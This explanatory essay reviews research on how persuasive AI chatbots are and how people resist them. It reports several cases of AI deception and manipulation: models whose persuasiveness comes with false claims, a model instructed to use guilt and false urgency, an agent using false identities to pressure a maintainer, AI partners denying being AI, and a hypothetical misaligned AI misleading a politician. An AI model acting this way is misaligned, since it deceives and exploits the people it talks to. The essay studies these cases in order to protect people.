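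The researchers also trained models to persuade. In one method, a second model was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. The table shows how this and three other changes affected persuasion and accuracy.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (pp) |
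|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply with the highest prediction (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on past persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to use made-up information (largest Llama model) | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that false claims are a side effect of whatever makes a model persuasive. Telling the model to make things up didn't help, as it should have if falsehoods were more convincing than facts. David Rand, who worked on both Hackenburg's study and Lin's, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that has to produce many supporting facts may run short of true ones.

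Choosing replies by their predicted effect is a small version of the practice that Barnes thought cheap conversation would make possible, using about 1/500 as many conversations as she imagined. It raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, but added only 0.6 points to the leading companies' models. So practice on this scale helped weak models more than strong ones. The method chose only between replies that followed the same instructions, and it might do better if it could also choose between strategies.

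Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal information would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

### AI systems against skilled human persuaders

An effect of 10 or 15 points is hard to interpret without knowing what a person could achieve in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models from four companies with five groups of human persuaders. Participants typically spent 14 minutes discussing one of ten UK policies in writing with a stranger, and the researchers didn't tell them whether the stranger was a person or an AI.

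| Human persuaders | Who they were | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 people from an online research panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament that 1,154 people entered | 7.2 | 5.6 |
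| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

To give the debaters a good chance of winning, the researchers let them choose the policies, gave them three weeks' notice, paid each of them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, the debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. This coaching improved their results by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

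The estimated effects of individual persuaders differed surprisingly little within each group. The best human moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, four fewer than the average for AI. Barnes had expected the most charismatic humans to achieve a great deal when they had plenty of time with someone, but fourteen minutes of typing seems to give them little chance to do so.

The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI reply as slowly as a debater and at about the same length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% CI −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less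 from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

This limits what the result implies about telephone calls. The AI wrote about 1,900 words in a conversation, at 294 words a message. Reading them aloud at a normal pace of 150 words a minute would take nearly 13 of the 14 minutes and leave the other person almost no time to speak. An AI system making a spoken call would lose much of this advantage, though it might gain others that typing doesn't allow.

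The results for the human persuaders also show how much the setting contributes. Unprepared random laypeople moved opinions by 4.7 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. On American doorsteps in the last two months of a general election, by contrast, personal contact changed fewer than one vote in a hundred. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a vote is harder to change than a rating. But the experiment's participants were paid to pay attention, had probably thought little about many of the policies, and were asked for their opinion again straight afterwards. Under those conditions, even an untrained person can be fairly persuasive. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says that asking for consent and briefing people beforehand also makes such experiments unlike a real campaign.

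In the study's last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier campaigns. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and talking to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, over three times as much. The AI persuaded six more people in every hundred to donate than the canvassers did, and those who donated gave about 13 pence more.

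Canvassers normally work face to face, and Roghanizad and Bohns found that strangers lose most of their influence when they ask by email. The donation experiment therefore removed one of the canvassers' main strengths by limiting them to text. It shows that an AI system can replace someone who raises money by text, but not that it would do better than the same person asking in person.

Most of these effects eventually faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again. The effect of talking to the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. In the earlier policy experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect had remained after one month. Fading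 matters a great deal to a campaign that needs people to stay persuaded until they vote in November, but it would not help someone who transferred her savings while she was still convinced.

At least some of the change in opinion was probably real, because a small effect remained ten months later. If participants had changed their answers only to please the researchers, it would be odd for them to still be doing so after that long.

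### Whether people noticed the false claims

Participants changed their views more when they received more evidence, as Mercier's account of open vigilance predicts. They also seem to have responded more to the substance of what the AI wrote than to its warmth.

But open vigilance is supposed to help people tell good reasons from bad ones, and the participants did very badly at this. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were just as likely to feel that they had learned a lot from them.

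Several things could explain this even if people do check what they hear. Hardly anything depended on the answer, so people had little reason to check. They also had very little time, with 37 claims in 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds.

Participants may also have known too little to notice mistakes, since few people know how many asylum seekers arrived last year or what a new railway would cost. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among people who knew more. The difference is fairly small, but it is in the direction expected if people check claims for plausibility.

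These explanations don't make the failure less dangerous, because a fraudster would create much the same conditions. If accurate and inaccurate claims persuade equally well, someone arguing a false case is at no disadvantage as long as he can invent enough supporting details. An AI system can invent them much faster than a person can.

The result looks inconsistent with Pfänder and Altay's finding that people can usually tell true news from false, but people may be fairly good at rejecting a strange story and still be bad at spotting a mistake in an ordinary one. Pfänder and Altay's participants judged one item at a time, knew they were judging its accuracy, and mostly saw false stories that may have been easy to doubt. A wrong percentage in the middle of a sensible argument is much less noticeable.

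### From opinions to actions

People can move ten points on an attitude scale without acting on the change. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues chose petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs, and told the AI models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Anyone who signed also had to agree to receive messages from the organisation. The seven-minute conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

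The first experiment also included a duller task, in which participants could click on the screen up to 100 times to raise three pence per click for the organisation behind the petition. People who had talked to a persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average than the control group, and the difference was no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty. This might mean that a conversation has less influence when people have to make an effort, but it is only a hint, because an average number of clicks isn't directly comparable with the share of people who signed.

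The second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, again found no clear relation between effects on opinions and effects on signing. The correlation was 0.18, compared with 0.05 in the first. Small numbers of data points don't fully explain this, because with the same number of points, how much participants said they had learned correlated with changes in their opinions at 0.87 and 0.85, and with signing at −0.15 and −0.16. The experiments could therefore detect a strong relation when there was one. (Learning and opinions were both self-reported, which may have inflated the link between them.)

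In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for getting people to plan exactly when and how they would sign and 20.6 for leading them through increasingly definite commitments. A combined approach, in which the model could choose any of the strategies, raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Most of these strategies give people no new reason to think the cause is a good one.

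The explanation seems to lie in who responded. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already supported it. The conversations therefore mostly got people to do something they already agreed with, much as Working America's canvassers in North Carolina raised turnout more easily than they changed votes. A vigilant listener has no reason to resist this, because someone who already opposes nuclear weapons can sign a petition against them without acting on a belief they would otherwise reject.

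This makes the petition results weaker evidence of gullibility than they look, but not reassuring about fraud. The bank caller also relies on his target's existing desire to protect her savings. If AI systems are best at getting people to act on what they already want, they would also be effective with requests that look like self-protection. Unlike people who supported a petition, who could see what they were signing, the bank caller's target is wrong about what her action will do.

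### Money, health and politics

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues came closer to testing whether an AI system could get people to act against their own interests. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India made decisions about investments, dietary supplements or public policy. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had told to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. Others talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. The control group read cards that favoured one side.

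In the investment experiments, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 (or a similar sum in their own currency) between a safe fund and a risky one, and the AI argued for one of the funds. They then received a real £1 bonus and could stake any part of it on their chosen allocation, with a chance to double it, keep it or lose half. Talking to either version of the AI made people more likely than the control group to change their allocation and to stake money on it.

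Still, a cautious person could reasonably have staked the bonus, as the AI encouraged. If the three outcomes were equally likely, a £1 stake would return £1.17 on average. The most anyone could lose was 50 pence, and they could gain £1. By the threshold rule, someone should therefore stake the money if she thinks winning is at least half as likely as losing.

The AI did less well in the other domains. On public policy, it changed opinions and made people more willing to sign a petition, but it had no detectable effect on whether they gave up part of their bonus. On health, the manipulative version got more people to reverse their preference between two invented supplements. Neither version had a detectable effect on whether people spent their bonus on trying one of the supplements. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the study, King (2026) concludes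 that success in one domain doesn't predict success in another.

The health result isn't good evidence that people are more careful about what they swallow than about a £1 investment. The cards in the health experiments, which the researchers presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive, so they were harder for the AI to beat. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, possibly because Google had trained it to be careful about health.

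In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it had manipulative instructions, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. Yet the two versions did not differ detectably in their effects on what people thought or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in opinion, perhaps because people resist obvious pressure, but the AI may also have used these appeals more when someone was already resisting. Disparaging other groups and raising doubts about the person's surroundings were associated with larger changes, so people didn't resist every kind of manipulation.

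Participants in India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to commit money on health and policy, even though the AI strengthened their beliefs less. Learned caution would be expected to vary between countries, but so did the tasks, the value of the bonuses and the kind of people who join online panels, so the comparison can't separate learned caution from inherited caution.

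### The missing experiment

The stakes in all these experiments were low. The table sets the most that a participant could lose beside the effect of the conversation.

| What the AI tried to change | Most the participant could lose | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on a policy | Nothing | 9.4 points on average |
| Signing a petition | Some privacy and a tidy inbox | 12.8 and 19.7 pp more people signed |
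| Giving to charity from a £1 bonus | £1 | 21.3 pence more on average |
| Staking a £1 bonus on an investment | 50 pence | More people staked money |
| Doing something that would seriously harm the participant if the message were false | Savings, job or safety | Not tested |

None of these studies tests the last row, which is the claim in the evolutionary argument, and the rows above it are a poor basis for guessing. If people become more careful as the stakes rise, the effect could fall almost to nothing. But an effect of even one person in a thousand would be enough to support a large fraud, and experiments of this size could easily miss it. The donation experiment compared 1,528 people who talked to the AI with 341 in the control group. An effect that small would mean, on average, one or two extra people persuaded among the 1,528, too few to distinguish from chance.

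The UK AI Security Institute reported a case in August 2026 in which the person had more to lose. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, used false identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source software project. Maintainers decide which changes go into software that other people rely on, so giving in to the wrong stranger can harm their users and their own reputation. The maintainer refused, but one case is very little evidence of how often such an approach would succeed.

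Researchers could fill part of the gap without harming anyone. Hofling's team stopped nurses before they could give patients what the nurses believed was a dangerous dose. A company could ask its staff to agree to occasional security tests, then have an AI system call some of them and ask for a password or an urgent payment. The system would block the payment or cancel the password before any damage occurred. If human callers made the same request to other employees, chosen at random, the company would learn how often people gave in and whether the AI made a difference.

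## Whether an AI system still counts as an unfamiliar party

People can be wary of a stranger only if they recognize him as one. Premise 4, that present-day situations offer the cues that trigger people's caution, could fail for AI systems in two ways. A chatbot might arouse little suspicion even in a first conversation, because it sounds knowledgeable and kind and seems to have nothing to gain. It might also have become familiar through repeated use. If someone has asked the same chatbot for advice every day for a year, we can't use the evolutionary argument about strangers to predict how far she will trust it.

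### Signs of trustworthiness that cost nothing

Speaking fluently about pension law usually takes years of study, and helping somebody patiently takes time the helper could have spent on himself. Fluency and helpfulness are therefore some evidence that a person is worth listening to. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) argues that they are much weaker evidence about an AI system, which easily produces both whether or not its answer is right. He calls these features, along with an apparent lack of self-interest, *honest non-signals*, because the system really has them but they don't carry the information they would in a human.

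People already ignore many claims that take no effort to make, such as a café's claim to serve the best coffee in town. Maynard thinks they will find it harder to ignore such claims from AI. A chatbot's answer looks as if it took a lot of effort, whereas people know that a slogan takes none. The café also has an obvious reason to praise its coffee, and its slogan doesn't answer a question you asked.

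Maynard's hypothesis is about systems that companies design to be useful, and he leaves deliberate manipulation aside. But if a campaign instructs a chatbot to persuade you, the campaign has a stake in the conversation, and the chatbot's apparent neutrality is misleading.

Maynard suggests four ways in which AI systems could get past people's vigilance. One is fluency, for which the evidence is fairly good, at least for people in general. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people judge a statement truer when it is easy to take in. Maynard cites experiments in which this happened even when participants knew better, and others in which a warning didn't stop it. He says researchers still need to test whether AI-written text gains more from this than equally polished text by a person.

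In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 participants rated fluent falsehoods 6.28 on average and the truth 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. They couldn't tell the two apart, but people also miss clumsily written falsehoods about subjects they don't know. Fluency seems to explain little of AI's advantage over skilled human debaters. That advantage disappeared when Hackenburg's team made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, even though its prose was presumably as polished as before.

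Maynard also suggests that people treat a warm, knowledgeable system as they would a person with those qualities, although the system can't be hurt, embarrassed or sacked. This is mostly conjecture. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm an AI system was and how closely it tailored its replies to the user's context, and found that neither had a significant effect on trust. Participants tended to be easier to persuade if they thought the system competent and harder to persuade if they trusted it emotionally.

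Third, people may let AI do the judging for them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to believe a message from her bank is relying on it instead of her own vigilance. Maynard cites a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI were less inclined to think critically, but he notes that people who are less inclined to think critically may simply be drawn to AI. Asking the chatbot could even protect her if it has no connection to the sender.

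The evidence on flattery is stronger. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. This helps explain why chatbots tend to agree with their users, but it doesn't show that users are worse at noticing flattery from a machine than from a person. Flattery may keep someone using a chatbot, but it is a poor way to give them a new belief.

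Maynard expects all these effects to be weaker when people have been warned, know that a decision is serious, know the subject well, have seen the system fail or are comparing it with other sources. By expecting weaker effects on serious decisions, he concedes much of premise 3. His hypothesis is mainly about what people absorb from everyday questions, and it gives little reason to expect a chatbot to persuade someone to hand over her savings in one conversation, unless she doesn't realise that her savings are at stake.

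### Whether people can learn to distrust a helpful machine

People learned over the twentieth century that advertisers exaggerate, and Maynard accepts that they might learn to be suspicious of AI in the same way. But everyone can see what an advertisement is for, while users often don't notice a chatbot's mistakes and so don't learn from them.

Learning to distrust a particular style probably wouldn't help for long. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* describes a more sophisticated reader, who treats constant confidence as a warning sign and admissions of uncertainty as a sign of care. That works until companies find that users like such admissions and train their models to produce more of them. It is better to look for the speaker's motive, which matters whatever the style.

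In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the effect of telling people about a chatbot's motive. They had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and to hide this aim. Some participants saw no notice, some saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and some saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The general warning explained that people can "prompt" AI systems to persuade or manipulate, and that such systems may present only one side of an issue. In the second experiment, some participants also got a specific warning about which side the AI would take.

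| Experiment | What participants learned | Effect on how far they moved (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | That they were talking to an AI | 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 with no notice |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | That, and the chatbot's aim, method and instructions | 6.3 points |
| Orchinik and Rand, housing policy | General warning | 1.8 points less (95% CI 0.7 to 2.9) |
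| Orchinik and Rand, 15 political questions | General warning | 3.2 points less (95% CI 0.0 to 6.5) |
| Orchinik and Rand, 15 political questions | General and specific warnings | 3.5 points less (95% CI 0.1 to 6.9) |

Across both American experiments, the warnings reduced the shift in people's answers by 48%, and the general warning alone reduced it by 46%. Knowing which side the AI would take made no detectable difference, though the confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a difference of a few points.

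These percentages may understate how well the warnings worked. The AI nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time, even when nobody tries to persuade them. Some of the movement in the control group was therefore not due to persuasion, so no warning could have prevented it.

The AI label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of the British participants did, including those who saw no label. Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. If these results hold elsewhere, that rule will do little to protect people from chatbots they already recognise as AI.

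Truth-default theory predicts that a reminder will make a large difference. In these experiments, a reminder roughly halved the effect, which favours the theory, at least for conversations about politics. But participants had little at stake and so little reason to check, and the experiments don't show how people would respond to a request when they had more to lose.

Even British participants who had been warned, and had read the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its purpose, moved 6.3 points towards its view. That may have been reasonable if its arguments were good. The results don't show whether the warning made people better at rejecting false claims or merely less willing to accept any claim. Participants' general trust in AI fell by less than a point out of 100, which could be chance, so the warning doesn't seem to have put them off AI altogether.

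*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested teaching people instead of warning them. Participants played the part of a language model in training, and AI systems then persuaded them less in a range of realistic situations. They also learned more about AI, but neither this nor their trust in AI explained the effect, so it isn't clear what helped them. One situation came from MakeMePay, an OpenAI test in which one AI model tries to get money out of another. Comparing the participants' results with those of AI models suggested that people may be harder to persuade to pay, so developers who measure persuasion only on AI models may overestimate the danger.

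### When the AI is no longer a stranger

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes describes two kinds of AI system that would gain people's trust before persuading them. A *companion* has a personality tailored to one user, who can talk to it as much as they like. After some months, there is an even chance that the user has formed an emotional bond with it and that it influences their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. Whoever controls the companion decides which opinions it promotes.

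Users come to trust an AI assistant because it is useful. It gives a user correct train times and other answers she can check, so she starts asking it about things she can't. Eventually she reads the news mostly in its summaries and finds it hard to switch to another product.

The assistant builds the kind of track record that justified a large risk in the worked example on confirmed truths. But being right is better evidence of competence than of good intentions. An assistant that has correctly answered a thousand questions about trains may still recommend its owner's insurance. Users also associate the track record with the product's name, and the company can change the system behind that name. In Hackenburg's experiments, the newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one but less accurate. A user who had learned to trust the older version would have had no obvious reason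 to reconsider that trust.

We can't score Barnes's 2021 forecast, which gave each kind of system a 30% chance, just by looking at which products exist. Someone would have to give tailored companions to a random sample of people for several months and see whether half of them became attached to their companion and adopted its opinions. Her deadline is also hard to date, because she set it a year before AI systems can plan strategically over long periods.

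Her sketches of life five years later are easier to compare with 2026. In the pessimistic one, nearly all teenagers have tried a companion and 30% of young single people talk to one regularly. In the optimistic one, perhaps 5% of the population use romantic chatbots and find it embarrassing. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites a *Harvard Business Review* article that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI in 2025. The ranking suggests that companions have caught on, but it doesn't show which percentage was closer. In her middle scenario, assistants learn from users' feedback to give them compelling arguments for what they already think. The research on flattery suggests that she was right about the direction.

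### A week of friendly messages

The nearest thing to a test of the companion scenario is a study that imitated romance fraud. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It waited before replying, made small typing mistakes and got back in touch after long silences. The human partners worked at a university and had six hours of training in the fraudsters' methods. All the conversations were platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app.

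Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. They trusted the AI partner more overall (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time if people trusted both partners equally). The gap was clearest for emotional trust, while the difference in how reliable the partners seemed could be due to chance. Ten people (46%) installed the AI's app and four (18%) installed the human's.

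Gressel and his co-authors give no p-value for the difference in installations. Every volunteer dealt with both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many of the four who installed the human's app were also among the ten who installed the AI's. If all four were, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If none were, it gives about 0.18, which would be weak evidence of a difference. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app from the AI and a puzzle app from the human, and more people may simply have wanted the first.

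To test the evolutionary argument, the study would have needed a comparison with a stranger who asked on the first day. People often do small favours for someone they have just met, so we can't tell how much the week of friendship contributed. The volunteers had also agreed to talk to both partners every day, so the study doesn't show how many people would have replied to an unexpected message.

The study does show how well a false identity can survive a week of conversation. The volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI partner. When it forgot a name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the volunteers accepted this. One volunteer asked her new friend whether he was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified it correctly,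 using clues that nobody had previously had enough reason to put together.

Gressel's team also interviewed 145 people who had worked for the gangs that run these frauds. In one division of about 300 people, 87% worked on finding targets and gaining their trust. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 on said they used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None described a fraud that AI ran from start to finish, partly because forced labour was still cheaper.

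The gangs leave the last stage, getting the money, to their most skilled people. This suggests that many targets remain cautious about a large payment even when someone they have trusted for weeks proposes it, which fits the view that people need more evidence as the stakes rise. The gangs may also want senior staff to handle the money.

### Whether regular use makes people easier to persuade

Most people who use an AI system regularly know what it is. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians talked to the same AI model once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths. Participants mostly remained as convinced of their positions as they had been at the start. This is some evidence against the idea that each conversation makes people easier to persuade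 in the next.

The study was a hard test for the AI, though. Early in each conversation, the researchers offered participants ready-made replies that challenged it, such as asking whether it was sure. One ten-turn chat a week is also very different from living with a companion. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four conversations, and they may have differed from those who dropped out.

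People who trusted AI more reported larger changes of opinion, and so did people who enjoy thinking hard. Maynard had speculated that sophisticated users might be more vulnerable because they use AI more and are confident they would notice if it misled them. The Italian result fits his speculation, but people who enjoy thinking may just be more willing to change their minds for a good reason. These findings are correlations, which don't justify the word "only" in the paper's title.

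Cause and effect are just as hard to separate in other studies of trust. Frequent users trusted the AI more in *Personalized to Persuade*, but either the use or the trust could have come first. *How AI Companionship Develops* followed users of AI companions over time. The psychological impact was most closely associated with how much they used the companion, how far they saw it as acting for itself, and how strong a one-sided relationship they felt with it. These are signs of attachment, and they don't show whether an attached user would take the companion's advice about money.

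*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) proposes another route, *deferred trust*, in which people who distrust other people turn to AI because it seems more competent or neutral. If this is right, experience of dishonest salesmen could make someone less careful with a machine, because she would overlook that someone may still be using it to sell her something.

### Borrowed voices

A caller who sounds like your daughter can exploit your relationship with her instead of building his own. Voice-cloning software copies a person's accent, pitch and rhythm from a recording and can then say anything in that person's voice. A minute of audio may be enough, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

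People used to be right to rely on a familiar voice. Suppose that someone calls to ask for money, and that before considering the voice you think it equally likely that she is your daughter or an impostor. If an impostor could imitate your daughter convincingly one time in 100, recognising the voice raises the probability that it is her to

1 / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99.

By the threshold rule, helping is worthwhile even if the loss from being wrong would be almost 100 times the gain from being right. But if cloning lets an impostor succeed nine times in ten, the same voice raises the probability only to 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 0.53, and helping is worthwhile only if the loss would be no more than about 1.1 times the gain.

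This is the clearest failure of premise 4. A familiar voice used to be hard to fake, like the gazelle's jumping, and people still trust it as if it were. Seeing the caller's face may not help much either. Gressel and colleagues found that the gangs routinely use face-swapping software on short video calls meant to prove who they are.

A familiar face seems to have much less influence when people know that it is fake. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied 576 Americans. Some talked about sustainability with a speaking avatar that resembled Greta Thunberg, Emma Watson, an unnamed woman or a beluga whale, while others typed messages to a chatbot or had no conversation. All of them then chose between products in a simulated shop. Participants knew beforehand that neither celebrity was involved, and the two famous likenesses did no better than the unnamed woman.

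All four avatars led people to choose more sustainable products than the typed chatbot did. So a voice and a face may partly make up for an AI system being able to say less aloud than in writing. Half of the participants returned about two months later, and only the whale's group still chose differently from the people who had no conversation.

### The dispute over powerful AI

People who worry about much more capable AI systems often have something like Barnes's assistant in mind. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on an online forum, argues that we should picture a very useful adviser rather than a salesman. People have every incentive to believe such an adviser, and the question is whether they will notice when one piece of advice is false.

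The essay describes a hypothetical politician whose AI system tries to turn him against a longtime adviser. He once ignored the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now it tells him that the adviser is secretly undermining him. A think tank's report and emails from voters seem to confirm this, but the AI has written or amplified much of this material. When he asks for evidence on the other side, it gives him the weakest it can find. The essay claims only that an AI could convince him of "slightly crazy" beliefs, not that one plus one is three.

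Mercier takes the opposite view. In *Bonus*, 80,000 Hours' compilation of interviews about advanced AI, he argues that even a superhuman system won't be that persuasive. In *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he says that people reject news that seems too implausible and otherwise judge it mainly by its source, such as a reliable newspaper or a colleague who knows the subject. A flood of machine-made junk shouldn't change this, because people weren't relying on unknown sources anyway. A summary of the interview adds that people's attention limits how much they read, however many articles exist, and that established media direct most of that attention.

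These are good reasons to expect false articles by unknown authors to have little effect. They apply less to an AI assistant, which already has its user's attention. Scarce attention may be why the user lets it choose her news. Mercier says that "everything stops working" if the people who select and pass on information become unreliable, but he is talking mainly about journalists and doubts that AI will make their work much harder. The essay warns that an AI system could take over the selection. The two sides therefore disagree less about how gullible people are than about who or what people will rely on for information.

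In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Mercier also says people sometimes fail to notice when several sources got their information from the same place. The politician's AI exploits this weakness. The politician thinks he has heard from a think tank and his voters as well as his AI, but all three may amount to a single source.

The essay is less convincing about why he wouldn't check. It argues that people who distrust a very capable AI will fall behind those who trust it, because checking slows them down. But he could follow the AI on a thousand small matters, have someone independently investigate the five that could do serious harm, and lose very little time. The threshold rule recommends much the same policy. This policy would fail if the AI could lead him to a harmful decision through many small steps, none of which seemed worth checking.

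The essay also cites the tobacco executives who long maintained that smoking was safe as evidence that people hold on to false beliefs when others try to correct them. But those executives made money from cigarettes, so they had a reason to say this whatever they believed. Their example is poor evidence of how people respond when an adviser's lie will harm them.

Rival AI systems might expose the lie. According to the essay, we probably can't count on this, because the systems might cooperate or be unable to see each other's work. Even if they argued in front of the politician, he might not know which to believe. But he would at least know the matter was in dispute, which he doesn't in the original story.

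### What would protect people

The warning experiments support telling people about motives, but a rule that chatbots must disclose their purpose only works if the people running them comply. Criminals who use chatbots to steal people's savings won't. Gressel and colleagues told three leading AI models to pose as a human and then asked them in several ways whether they were AI. None disclosed it in any trial.

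A school or a bank can give a general warning without help from whoever runs the chatbot, and in the American experiments it worked about as well as the specific one. Timing may matter too. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite research in which people seldom noticed an AI's manipulative remarks but complied less when warned at the moment of decision. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people may stop paying attention to warnings they see all the time.

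A truly independent second source can protect people better than any warning. In the cloned-voice example, you could hang up and call your daughter on the number you already have. If an impostor could answer that call only one time in 1,000, and the person who answers confirms the request, the probability that it is genuine rises from 0.53 to more than 0.999. Calling a number that the caller gives you adds nothing, because an impostor would certainly answer it.

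The same test applies to advice. Two chatbots built on the same model may share the same faults, and an article that your assistant found and summarised isn't an independent check on it. The essay on powerful AI recommends giving competing systems a chance to catch one another's lies, and avoiding large shared memories that copies of one system could use to coordinate across a government. If Mercier is right that people mostly follow trusted sources, keeping newspapers and other institutions reliable is at least as important.

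Fraudsters rely on hurry, and a day's delay before a large payment would help mainly by giving the target time to call her bank or her daughter. Waiting alone probably wouldn't weaken the persuasion much, since more than a third of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. A delay therefore helps less if the target spends it talking to her AI companion or assistant. In that case, her bank could require confirmation from someone she chose before the persuasion began, such as a relative whom staff would call on a number already on file.
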